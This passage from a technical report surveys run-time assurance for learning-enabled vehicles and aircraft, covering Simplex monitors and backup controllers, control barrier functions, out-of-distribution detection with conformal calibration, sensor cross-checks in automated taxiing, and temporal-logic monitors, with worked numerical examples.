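This argument does not depend on how the learned controller chose its action. The conclusion would hold even if the controller's parameters changed every second or an engineer replaced it with a random-number generator. Hobbs and colleagues therefore hold that engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller. Simplex avoids the weakness that Haugh and colleagues saw in formal proofs because its proof concerns only the monitor, the switch, the backup controller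 and the physical vehicle, so learning elsewhere does not affect the proof.

This argument holds only if the learning is kept separate from everything the proof relies on. It fails if the learned component can send commands that bypass the switch or can alter the monitor's memory. It also fails if online learning changes the perception software that supplies the monitor's distance measurements. A designer who wants to use the argument therefore has to decide which parameters may change in the field and ensure that the proof depends on none of them.

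The guarantee also covers only the hazards that engineers used to define the set, so a set based on collisions would not stop a vehicle from avoiding brown ground. An update may also leave the vehicle safe but useless. If a learned controller deteriorates until it proposes a dangerous action at every check, the backup will brake every time and the vehicle will not move. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts cost money, can fail and give an attacker more targets.

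### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

If the monitor simply switches between the two controllers, a vehicle near the edge of the recoverable set may alternate rapidly between the learned controller's acceleration and the backup's full braking, which wears out the machinery and may disrupt equipment on board. Designers can reduce this by keeping the backup in control until the system meets a separate condition for returning control to the learned controller. Another method, the *control barrier function*, changes the learned controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

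The method starts with a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate *f(x) + g(x)u*, where *u* is the command, and the learned controller asks for *u_des*. The filter then solves this problem at each moment:

*choose the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0*

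The first term of the condition is the rate at which *h* changes. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases as *h* increases. Well inside the safe set, the condition lets *h* fall quickly, so most commands pass unchanged. At the edge, the condition does not let *h* fall at all, so the system cannot leave the set.

For the undamaged vehicle, a suitable choice is *h* = 10*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. This is zero exactly when the vehicle needs all the remaining distance to stop. Its rate of change is −10*v* − 2*vu*, where *u* is now the acceleration. If *α(h)* is simply *k* times *h*, the condition becomes

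*u ≤ −5 + k·h ÷ 2v*

With *k* = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² has these results:

| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 4.2 m/s² | Passes unchanged |
| 40 m | 0.8 m/s² | Reduced to 0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | −2.5 m/s² | Replaced by half-strength braking |
| 22.5 m | −5 m/s² | Replaced by full braking |

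The filter starts to intervene at 43.5 metres, much earlier than the switch, but gently. With *k* = 5 it would start at about 26.7 metres and go from a free hand to full braking within some four metres. Designers can therefore choose between early, mild corrections and late, abrupt ones. (The figures assume that the filter adjusts the command continuously. One that acts at intervals needs an extra margin.)

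Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering in simulations of a simple vehicle approaching a barrier. All the methods kept the vehicle within similar limits, with the filters slightly more cautious. The hard part of filtering is finding *h*. This takes one line of algebra for a car and a wall, but for a machine with dozens of state variables there may be no practical way to find a function whose safe set is large enough to be useful. The filter can also fail to find any command that satisfies its condition, such as after an unexpected gust, so it still needs a backup controller. The filter also depends on the model of the vehicle as much as a switch does, since the 10 in *h* is twice the braking rate.

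The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, has tested the method in practice. Outsiders run experiments there by uploading their own code over the internet to drive a swarm of small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The staff can't verify every program, so they treat each as a black box and use control barrier functions to prevent collisions. This is good evidence that a filter can work even when the controller keeps changing. The conditions are far easier than a battlefield's, though, because the robots follow a very simple model of motion and a motion-capture system tracks them.

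### Checking the backup plan during operation

Classic Simplex requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. Such a proof is feasible for braking, but much harder for aircraft that have to avoid each other in crowded airspace. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls.) In its design, neither controller has to be trustworthy, because the monitor checks each plan before the system relies on it.

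The learned controller proposes the next command. The backup controller then builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe state, for example "accelerate for 0.2 seconds, then brake to a stop". The monitor simulates the plan. If the system would stay safe during the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the last plan it stored.

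Mehmood and colleagues proved that this is safe if the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor never approves an unsafe one. The proof resembles the one for classic Simplex, with a stored plan in place of the recoverable set. They also proved a property they call transparency, which means that the learned controller keeps full control if it never proposes an unrecoverable command, the backup always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the monitor approves every safe plan. Safety without transparency would be worth little, because a monitor that rejected everything would also be safe.

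The researchers tested the design in simulation with groups of F-16s. The aircraft started around a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second, all at the same altitude, so they would collide without intervention. As the backup, the researchers used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They had adapted the networks to handle several aircraft, although most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered only two. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

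With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. Their closest approach was 5,342 feet, compared with 1,600 under Black-Box Simplex. In these runs, the monitor thus made a faulty backup safe and interfered less than the networks did alone.

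These were a few selected scenarios in which the aircraft cooperated. The monitor approved a joint plan for the whole group, which an enemy pilot, or even a friendly one outside the scheme, would not follow. The check for lasting safety required the aircraft to end up nearly level, with every pair having moved apart for several seconds, and assumed that they would keep flying straight afterwards.

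Computing time is another concern. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose a new command every two seconds. One processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds ahead between commands, which is probably too short for such a manoeuvre. A real formation would need parallel processors or faster code. In a separate case study with seven simulated ground robots, the researchers allowed for errors in measurement or motion by calculating every position the robots might reach. This calculation took about two milliseconds, but the robots had a much simpler model of motion than the F-16s.

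### Retraining the learned controller and handing control back

In the original Simplex, once the backup takes over, the learned controller stays disconnected until a person re-enables it. This is a problem for a vehicle on a long mission without a radio link. It also wastes information, since a rejected action is an example of what the controller should unlearn. The *Neural Simplex* design of Phan and colleagues addresses both problems.

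While the backup controller is driving, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, but they have no effect on the vehicle. The system simulates each proposed action for one time step. It gives the action a large penalty if the result would have been unrecoverable, and otherwise a score for performance. It then uses these examples to update the learned controller's parameters. This online learning happens only while the backup is in control.

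The system then needs a rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the learned controller's next action was acceptable, the two controllers might alternate constantly. Phan and colleagues proposed two stricter rules:

- Simulate the learned controller for a set number of steps, and hand back control if the monitor would not have to intervene in that time.
- Hand back control once the system is far enough from the boundary at which the monitor would intervene.

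The first rule tests the retrained controller, at least over a short period, while the second depends only on where the machine is. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor will take control away again if necessary.

A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s used the second rule. At full speed, the monitor intervenes if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The learned controller resumes control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees at least four time steps without another intervention.

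The rover made 10,000 trips across a field of obstacles, and the monitor intervened in 456 of them. The backup was in control for about 71,000 time steps, each of which produced one retraining update. The researchers ran the learned controller from 1,000 starting points without protection, both before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for three million more samples helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on places where the controller got into trouble.

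Progress was uneven. After 20,000 updates, the controller was safer, but its average score had fallen slightly, and the number of runs in which the rover neither reached its target nor got into danger had risen from 35 to 49. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results show that a controller can improve on familiar ground while a monitor protects it, but they are weak evidence of how a vehicle would perform in a new area.

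In another experiment, the same researchers trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart and compared two ways of handling dangerous actions. One method replaced each dangerous action with the backup's safe one and trained the controller on the replacement. The other trained the controller on the dangerous action itself, with a penalty. In tests from 1,000 starting points, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action every time, and those trained with penalties never did. A controller that learns only from corrected actions doesn't learn which of its own actions were dangerous, so if it keeps learning in the field, it may depend more and more on its monitor.

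### Recent designs and the ASTM standard

Most of these results come from simulation, where the monitor and the learned controller cannot interfere with each other's hardware. On a real vehicle they may share a computer. Neural networks usually run on large general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, which attackers can exploit in many ways, and on graphics processors whose response times vary. Nesti and colleagues addressed these problems by dividing one chip into two parts, kept separate by a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems. One part runs the neural network, and the other runs the monitor, the backup controller, and the functions that read the sensors and move the machine. If the network crashes, comes under attack or responds too late, the other part can continue without it.

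Researchers built the design into two physical machines, a pendulum on a rotating arm and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and reported that the backup prevented faults that the learned component would have caused. For the pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the backup would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for equations to cover every hazard, so the researchers set limits on quantities such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. Such limits are practical, but engineers have to justify them by testing, because there is no proof that the backup can recover from every state the limits permit.

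In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those that process language and images) should help vehicles and drones with perception and planning but not control them directly. A Simplex layer with a verified backup controller would sit beneath the models. The paper is a research agenda and provides no evidence about how well this arrangement works.

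ASTM International, a standards organisation, published its first standard on run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. It describes a design that follows Simplex, in which verification focuses mainly on the monitor, the backup and the switch. A second edition in 2021 allowed for other kinds of filter, and its title refers to aircraft systems in general. The standard gives developers and certifying authorities a common design to discuss, but developers still have to show that the recoverable set of a particular aircraft is correct.

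F3269 also allows for several backup controllers, which can conflict. An aircraft might have one backup to avoid the ground, another to avoid other aircraft and a third to stay out of forbidden airspace. Each could be safe on its own but command a manoeuvre that another is designed to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe one experimental system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and so might climb away from a hillside into forbidden airspace. A single backup that accounts for all the dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

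### Conditions for the guarantee

The first condition is a correct model of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers can relax this condition by assuming a range of behaviour and requiring safety in the worst case. If they assume that braking could range from 3 to 5 m/s², the monitor will act at 42.6 metres and the damage in the worked example will do no harm. However, an undamaged vehicle must also keep that distance, and a vehicle whose brakes fall to 2 m/s² is still unprotected because it would need over 62 metres. A monitor that simulates the backup can use a new braking figure more easily than one with a stored map of safe states, but an onboard system must first measure the change correctly.

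The monitor also needs accurate data on the machine's state. Hobbs and colleagues note that an undetected fault in an F-16's navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and does not intervene if equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot must then fly without it, but an uncrewed vehicle may have nobody to take over.

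The threshold calculation has to include the time that the monitor, the switch and the brakes take to act. If the brakes in the worked example took half a second to respond, the vehicle would travel another 7.7 metres at 15.4 m/s, and the threshold would rise to about 34.5 metres. The calculation has to use the longest possible delay, not the average, because a single late response can be enough for a collision.

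Finally, the backup has to work when the monitor switches to it. Phan and colleagues also tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, whose backup can only turn off the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before the patient receives an overdose. Stopping a vehicle is a stronger remedy, although a stationary vehicle may be an easy target in combat. The backup must also remain available after the kind of failure that makes it necessary. In most vehicles both controllers use the same brakes, so a second controller does not protect against brake damage.

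## Detecting that the system misreads its surroundings

A monitor with a proven backup controller can still let a vehicle crash if it has the wrong distance to the obstacle. One example is a vehicle that drives at 15 m/s and has to start braking 26.8 metres from an obstacle. If the learned controller and the monitor both rely on camera software that overestimates every distance by 10 metres, the monitor will trigger braking only 16.8 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle will hit it at 7.5 to 10 m/s. If the software misses the obstacle altogether, the monitor will not intervene.

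Running the monitor on a separate computer does not help if both computers use the same processed sensor data. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) represent a vehicle's software as a graph whose arrows show which function depends on which, because faults can spread along those arrows. For example, if a learned obstacle detector and its safety check use the same preprocessed data, a single preprocessing fault can make both miss an obstacle. Once the preprocessing and the detector have both failed, the chance of a wrong driving command is *f₁ × f₃*, where *f₁* is the probability that a missed obstacle leads to a wrong command and *f₃* is the probability that the fault spreads to the safety check. With a working independent check, the chance is zero. Bansal and colleagues therefore forbid the safety check from using anything the guarded component depends on.

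A monitor rarely has a correct picture of the surroundings to compare with the system's own, so it has to look for indirect evidence of a misreading. This evidence can include unfamiliar input, disagreement between independent sensors, or physically impossible changes in the system's picture.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the data the system trained on. A snow scene is an example for a vehicle that trained only in summer. The network still produces an answer for such an input, sometimes with high confidence, so a monitor needs to score how unfamiliar each input is. One possible score is the distance between the network's internal representation of the new image and its representations of the most similar training images. Another comes from a second network trained to compress and rebuild images. Its rebuilding error tends to be larger for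 unfamiliar images.

A score of 7.3 means little until engineers know what ordinary images score. *Conformal anomaly detection* makes the comparison in four steps:

1. Engineers set aside *n* ordinary inputs that they did not use for training. This is the calibration set. (Training inputs would score too low, because the model has already fitted them.)
2. They calculate and store the score of each one.
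3. In operation, the monitor scores each new input and calculates *p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)*.
4. It raises an alarm if *p* is at or below a chosen limit.

If a new input's strangeness score is higher than all 99 calibration scores, *p* is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. If four of the calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05.

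The method guarantees a limit on false alarms if the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, so that the 100 inputs could equally well have arrived in any order. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Each of the 100 is then equally likely to have the highest score, so an ordinary new input will score highest at most 1% of the time. In general, the probability that an ordinary input gets a *p* at or below any chosen threshold is no greater than that threshold.

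The guarantee on false alarms holds for any score, including a useless one. If engineers used random numbers as scores, the monitor would still raise false alarms on only 1% of ordinary inputs, but it would also catch only 1% of misreadings. The guarantee does not cover how many misreadings the monitor catches, which depends on the quality of the score.

At ten images per second, a limit of 1% allows 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a limit of 1 in 36,000, and therefore at least 35,999 calibration inputs, since *p* can never be smaller than 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for their particular set may be above the limit. With a 1% limit and 99 calibration inputs, there is about a 13% chance that the true rate is above 2%. With 9,999 inputs, it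 will almost certainly be between 0.7% and 1.3%.

### Why the calibration has to match

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, note that data recorded over time are not exchangeable. Each image from a moving vehicle resembles the one before, so a single odd-looking tree can set off a long run of alarms. Engineers can make the calibration inputs independent by taking one random moment from each recorded journey, as Lin and colleagues did for some of the methods they compared. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate then applies to one random moment of a new journey, and the chance of a false alarm at some point in the journey is much higher.

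Harmless differences can also set off alarms. A new camera, or a move from a training area in Germany to one in Norway, may make every image score slightly higher than the calibration set. The alarms would correctly signal a change in the data, but they would be of little use if the network still worked well on the new images.

Online learning can make the calibration out of date even if the surroundings stay the same. If the score comes from the learned model, every update can change how the model scores new images, while the stored scores stay the same. Suppose the largest of the 99 stored scores is 10. After an update that doubles every new score, an ordinary image that used to score 6 scores 12, and the monitor rates it as stranger than anything in the calibration set. After an update that halves new scores, an odd image that would have scored 18 scores 9 and may pass.

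To avoid this, the system can keep the calibration inputs on board and rescore them after each update. At 10 milliseconds per image, 10,000 images would take 100 seconds, which is too slow if updates arrive every few seconds. The system must also never learn from these images, or their scores will become too low.

Engineers could instead calculate the score with a separate network that never changes. The calibration would then survive updates, but the monitor would go on measuring unfamiliarity against the original training data. It would still raise alarms about snow after the vehicle had learned to drive in it. If the vehicle had forgotten how to recognise a ditch, the ditch would still look familiar to the monitor. (Detecting gradual drift is a different task, because it requires statistics over many inputs.)

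### Comparing independent sensors

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, demonstrated sensor cross-checks in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a project summary from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives the programme's goal as "continual assurance". Under this approach, developers establish provisional assurance during design, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change.

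Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and built the demonstration on a Boeing system for automatic taxiing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and this estimate guides the steering. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, described three monitors that estimate the same distance with conventional algorithms:

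- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities that satellite navigation reports. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. It is the last resort.

The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s makes the GPS monitor wrong by 3 metres, while a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² makes the inertial monitor wrong by 90 metres.

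A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. Another component uses the aircraft's position and where it would stop to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the command component from formal specifications, with proofs that both were correct.

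The three monitors check where the aircraft is, so they don't need to decide whether the network's estimate is right. A misreading has no effect on them unless it takes the aircraft towards the edge of the runway.

The engineers tested the design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. They tested a network trained only on morning images at 4 pm, and one trained only on afternoon images at noon. In the runs Cofer showed, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He gave no success rates or counts of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably. The vision monitor is only partly independent of the network, since low sun could spoil the images for both. In war, the enemy may jam GPS, leaving the aircraft with its two weaker monitors.

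Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because a runway has a known position and a painted line. No comparably simple algorithm exists for telling a soldier from a civilian. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) described perception as both a strength of neural networks and the hardest function to verify.

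Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on rules for safety-related AI. Boeing (2025) compared the system to an autopilot, with pilots constantly monitoring the aircraft and its surroundings.

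### An independent obstacle detector

*Synergistic Simplex* applies the same principle to obstacles on a road. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which adapts Simplex to perception. A conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in laser-scanner data, separately from the learned detector, and the vehicle brakes if the learned detector misses one that matters. The algorithm doesn't identify objects. It only establishes that something is there, which makes it simple enough for engineers to prove when it will work. Detection is certain if

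*height of obstacle ≥ k × distance + b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. At 26.8 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect anything at least 47 centimetres tall, so the vehicle can safely drive at 15 m/s if no obstacle is shorter than that. It is certain to detect a 30-centimetre rock only within 10 metres. With the same brakes and checking interval, the vehicle would have to slow to about 8.7 m/s to be sure of stopping for one.

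Perception Simplex tends to brake too often because it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety check use lane positions from the learned software. The vehicle brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid safety checks from using unverified information. The researchers argue that this is acceptable here because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, and because a vehicle that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

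In driving-simulator tests, the learned software was made to ignore a parked obstacle, and each design ran ten times in each situation. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the learned software alone always crashed, while the two safety designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, always stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, nothing crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the route planner so that it could plan again, and the vehicle finished 29 of 39 runs.

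Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence on their own, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the tests took place in daylight and clear weather, without traffic. These conditions exclude much of what a military vehicle would face.

The claim of independence is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers count two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even when both depend on a common source. They used a single network that turns camera and laser data into driving commands, and its lane and obstacle outputs probably share internal layers. One bad online update to those layers could damage both outputs.

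The researchers' formulas can be used to calculate the added risk when both functions fail. Suppose a lane fault has a 20% chance of causing a wrong command, and a missed obstacle has a 90% chance unless the safety check catches it. Suppose also that in Synergistic Simplex the lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the safety check. The chance of a wrong command is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no safety check. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the extra risk but exclude double faults from the guarantee of either design. In a system that learns online, double faults may be too common to exclude.

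### Impossible changes and known weak spots

An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with its nose pointed 10 degrees off the runway's direction moves sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.9 m/s. If a network's estimate of the aircraft's sideways position jumps by 4 metres in one second, at least one of the estimates before and after the jump must be wrong. A monitor can detect this without knowing the aircraft's true position.

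NASA researchers included such a check in a monitor for a similar taxiing network, which they studied in a flight simulator. As He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, explained, the monitor reads signals from the network, the camera and the aircraft once a second and checks them against about 30 rules. These are some of them:

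- The network's outputs must not jump around, or stay exactly the same for long.
- An aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing right for more than, say, ten seconds.
- The aircraft must be in a part of the runway that the training data covered.
- The image must be neither too dark, too bright nor too blurred.
- The system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.

Most of the rules tolerate brief violations, which would otherwise cause too many false alarms. Checks for jumps miss consistent errors, because a network that is always wrong by 4 metres, or that never detects an obstacle at all, still produces a smooth and physically possible picture.

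The rule about time came from testing. The network had trained only on images from 9 am. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, an earlier study by He, Schumann and Yu, found satisfactory results only between about 9 am and 1 pm, counting a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. Images from before 9 am were too dark, and by 3 pm the aircraft's shadow was visible on the runway. The later study found that performance declined after 2 pm, but its rule allows the network to operate until 2:30 pm.

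The NASA team also simulated dirt on the lens. A dirty patch made no difference in much of the image, but it could make the network fail if it was near the horizon or close to the front wheel. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears where it could make the first network fail. Another rule prevents the monitor from switching back and forth too often.

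He and colleagues noted that the weak spots depend strongly on how the network was trained. Online learning could therefore move them, leaving the monitor watching the wrong parts of the image. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so a new map based on 1,000 runs would take about 50 hours on one simulator. The two studies show where rules can come from, but they don't report how many misreadings the monitor caught or how many of its alarms were false.

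Software can also check a single image for impossible geometry. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. Suppose a network locates the four corners of a runway in an image. Each corner has two coordinates, which gives eight numbers, but the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns. The software finds the position and orientation that fit best and measures the remaining mismatch. If the mismatch is large, at least one corner is probably wrong. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each feature it detects, so the software can tolerate a larger mismatch in a blurred image. The check cannot detect an error that shifts all four corners together in a way that matches a different position, because this leaves no mismatch.

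### When unfamiliar does not mean wrong

The main objection to out-of-distribution detection is that a system may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and misread a familiar one. Suppose a network receives 1,000 images, of which 50 are unfamiliar. It misreads 10 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise 50 alarms, of which 40 would be unnecessary, and would still miss 19 of the 29 misreadings. The system that told American from Russian equipment by the lighting, for example, would probably misread a familiar vehicle in the other side's usual lighting, though neither the vehicle nor the lighting was new.

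Lin and colleagues demonstrated the first half of the objection with a simulated pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass to create conditions unlike those in the controller's training. On average, the controller still balanced the pole when the mass changed, but it did worse in stronger gravity and at certain pole lengths. In many of the changed conditions, the pole stayed safely upright even though the movements looked very unlikely given the training data.

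One research team concluded that a monitor should predict harm directly. Their design uses a vehicle's last five positions to predict the next five, then subtracts a required minimum distance from the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle. The minimum is 0.3 metres for a small simulated car in a corridor. The monitor raises an alarm if the result is smaller than an error margin.

The margin adapts to the monitor's own mistakes. At each step, the monitor sets it so that a share *δₜ* of its past errors would have exceeded it, and then updates that share:

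*δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)*

Here *eₜ* is 1 if the latest prediction to be checked was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 if not. Each mistake lowers *δₜ* by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is wrong. For any data, familiar or not, the average error rate over *T* steps is guaranteed to be at most 10% plus 21 ÷ *T*. That limit is 11% for 2,100 steps, but about 20% for the 200 steps of the car's longest runs. The mistakes can also cluster in the most dangerous places. Lin and colleagues saw sudden drops in performance at difficult points such as sharp corners.

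The monitor also learns. It saves the cases it predicted badly, trains additional predictors on them, and chooses the one that best matches the current situation. Keeping the old predictors reduces forgetting. Unlike most work on unfamiliar inputs, the study scored the monitor by the safety violations it caught, averaged over ten trials:

| Situation | Violations caught: prediction alone | Violations caught: full monitor | Correct alarms: prediction alone | Correct alarms: full monitor |
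|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% |
| Small car, heavy laser noise | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles (one in training) | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% |

The full monitor caught nearly all the violations but gave more false alarms. When laser beams were missing, the adaptive margin alone raised the share caught only from 48% to 56%, so most of the improvement came from the extra learning. That learning also changes the monitor during operation, so the monitor needs re-testing.

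Lin and colleagues' results depend heavily on the assumption that the monitor had error-free knowledge of the map, the obstacles and the car's position, even while the controller's laser data were faulty. The experiments therefore show how well a monitor with accurate information can predict the harm from another component's misreading. A real vehicle would first have to get that information, probably from independent sensors. The controllers had also stopped learning before the tests. The researchers suggested testing the monitor on systems that learn online, whose behaviour would keep changing the data the monitor receives.

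The objection is a good reason not to rely on unfamiliarity alone, and some designers already give it a smaller role. The NASA monitor responds to dirt only where dirt matters. He and colleagues justified this by the false alarms that a simpler rule would cause. Out-of-distribution monitoring is one of eight tools on Cofer's list for trustworthy machine learning. There is still a case for some kind of warning even when the system is probably coping, because earlier tests provide little evidence about conditions unlike those tested, and nobody knows how likely a misreading is in such conditions.

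The Collins taxiing system has a fourth monitor that checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. This monitor helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after the other monitors have slowed or stopped it. A false alarm from it makes the aircraft wait longer than necessary, but an unfamiliar image alone does not stop the aircraft on the runway.

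## Detecting a bad decision before it is carried out

A vehicle that identifies everything around it correctly can still choose a bad action. A monitor can sometimes detect the bad choice from a couple of signals, but in other cases it would need a better model of the situation than the vehicle has.

Haugh and colleagues illustrated formal methods with the rule that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating. This rule is easy to check because the monitor needs only two inputs, whether the turret is moving and whether the software has sent a command to fire. The check is the same regardless of the target or how the software chose it.

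Suppose the software has selected a truck, and the monitor has to establish whether the truck is a lawful target. No sensor measures lawfulness, which depends on such things as who is in the truck, what they are doing and who is nearby. A monitor with the same images and training as the targeting software would tend to repeat that software's mistakes. To do better, it needs either information that the software lacks, such as the positions of friendly vehicles, or better judgement. That judgement may have to come from a person, because if engineers had software that judged targets better, they would presumably use it to select the targets.

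Checking the software's target selections with a second, imperfect classifier can still reduce errors if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software selects an unlawful target in 20 of 1,000 engagements, and the second classifier flags 80% of those. It misses only 4. If both were trained on similar images, the second might flag only 30% and miss 14. If it also flags 10% of the 980 lawful targets, it raises 98 false alarms, compared with 16 correct flags in the first case and 6 in the second.

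Engineers can also write rules for parts of the decision. For example, a monitor can block any shot outside a permitted area, after a set time or without a recorded human approval. A shot that satisfies all these rules may still be unlawful.

### Rules that extend over time

Many rules concern the order and timing of events. Engineers often write them in *linear temporal logic*, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. *G p* means that *p* is true at every check from now on, *X p* that it is true at the next check, and *F p* that it becomes true eventually. The turret rule is then:

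*G (rotating → not fire)*

Suppose the barrel sways briefly after the turret stops, so the weapon must also hold its fire for one more check. The rule becomes:

*G (rotating → (not fire and X not fire))*

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe how software can turn such a formula into a finite state machine, a simple program that remembers only which of a few states it is in. This rule needs three states. The monitor begins in "ready" and moves at each check as follows:

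| Current state | Still, no fire | Still, fire | Rotating, no fire | Rotating, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Waiting | Violated |
| Waiting | Ready | Violated | Waiting | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor's verdict is "false" in the last state and "inconclusive" in the other two, because the weapon could still break the rule later. A monitor can reach the verdict "true" for some rules, but not for this one, because a violation remains possible however long the weapon has complied.

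For some rules, a monitor can never return the verdict "false". If the rule is that a vehicle must eventually reach its depot, a vehicle that has wandered for a week has not broken it, because it may still arrive. A deadline solves this. If the vehicle must arrive within an hour of the planned time, a three-hour detour to avoid branches would break the rule, but a simple monitor would report the violation only once the hour had passed.

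If a monitor detects a bad decision too late, the machine may have no way to comply with the rule, as with a car two feet from a wall. The design of Abate and colleagues therefore simulates the proposed commands and runs the result through the state machine before the first command takes effect. The learned controller may proceed only if the simulated path ends where a backup controller can keep the rule satisfied. This method resembles the stored plans of Black-Box Simplex but also covers rules about the order of events.

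### A shield worked by hand

A *shield* applies such rules to a learning agent by removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a hot-water tank, an example small enough to work through by hand.

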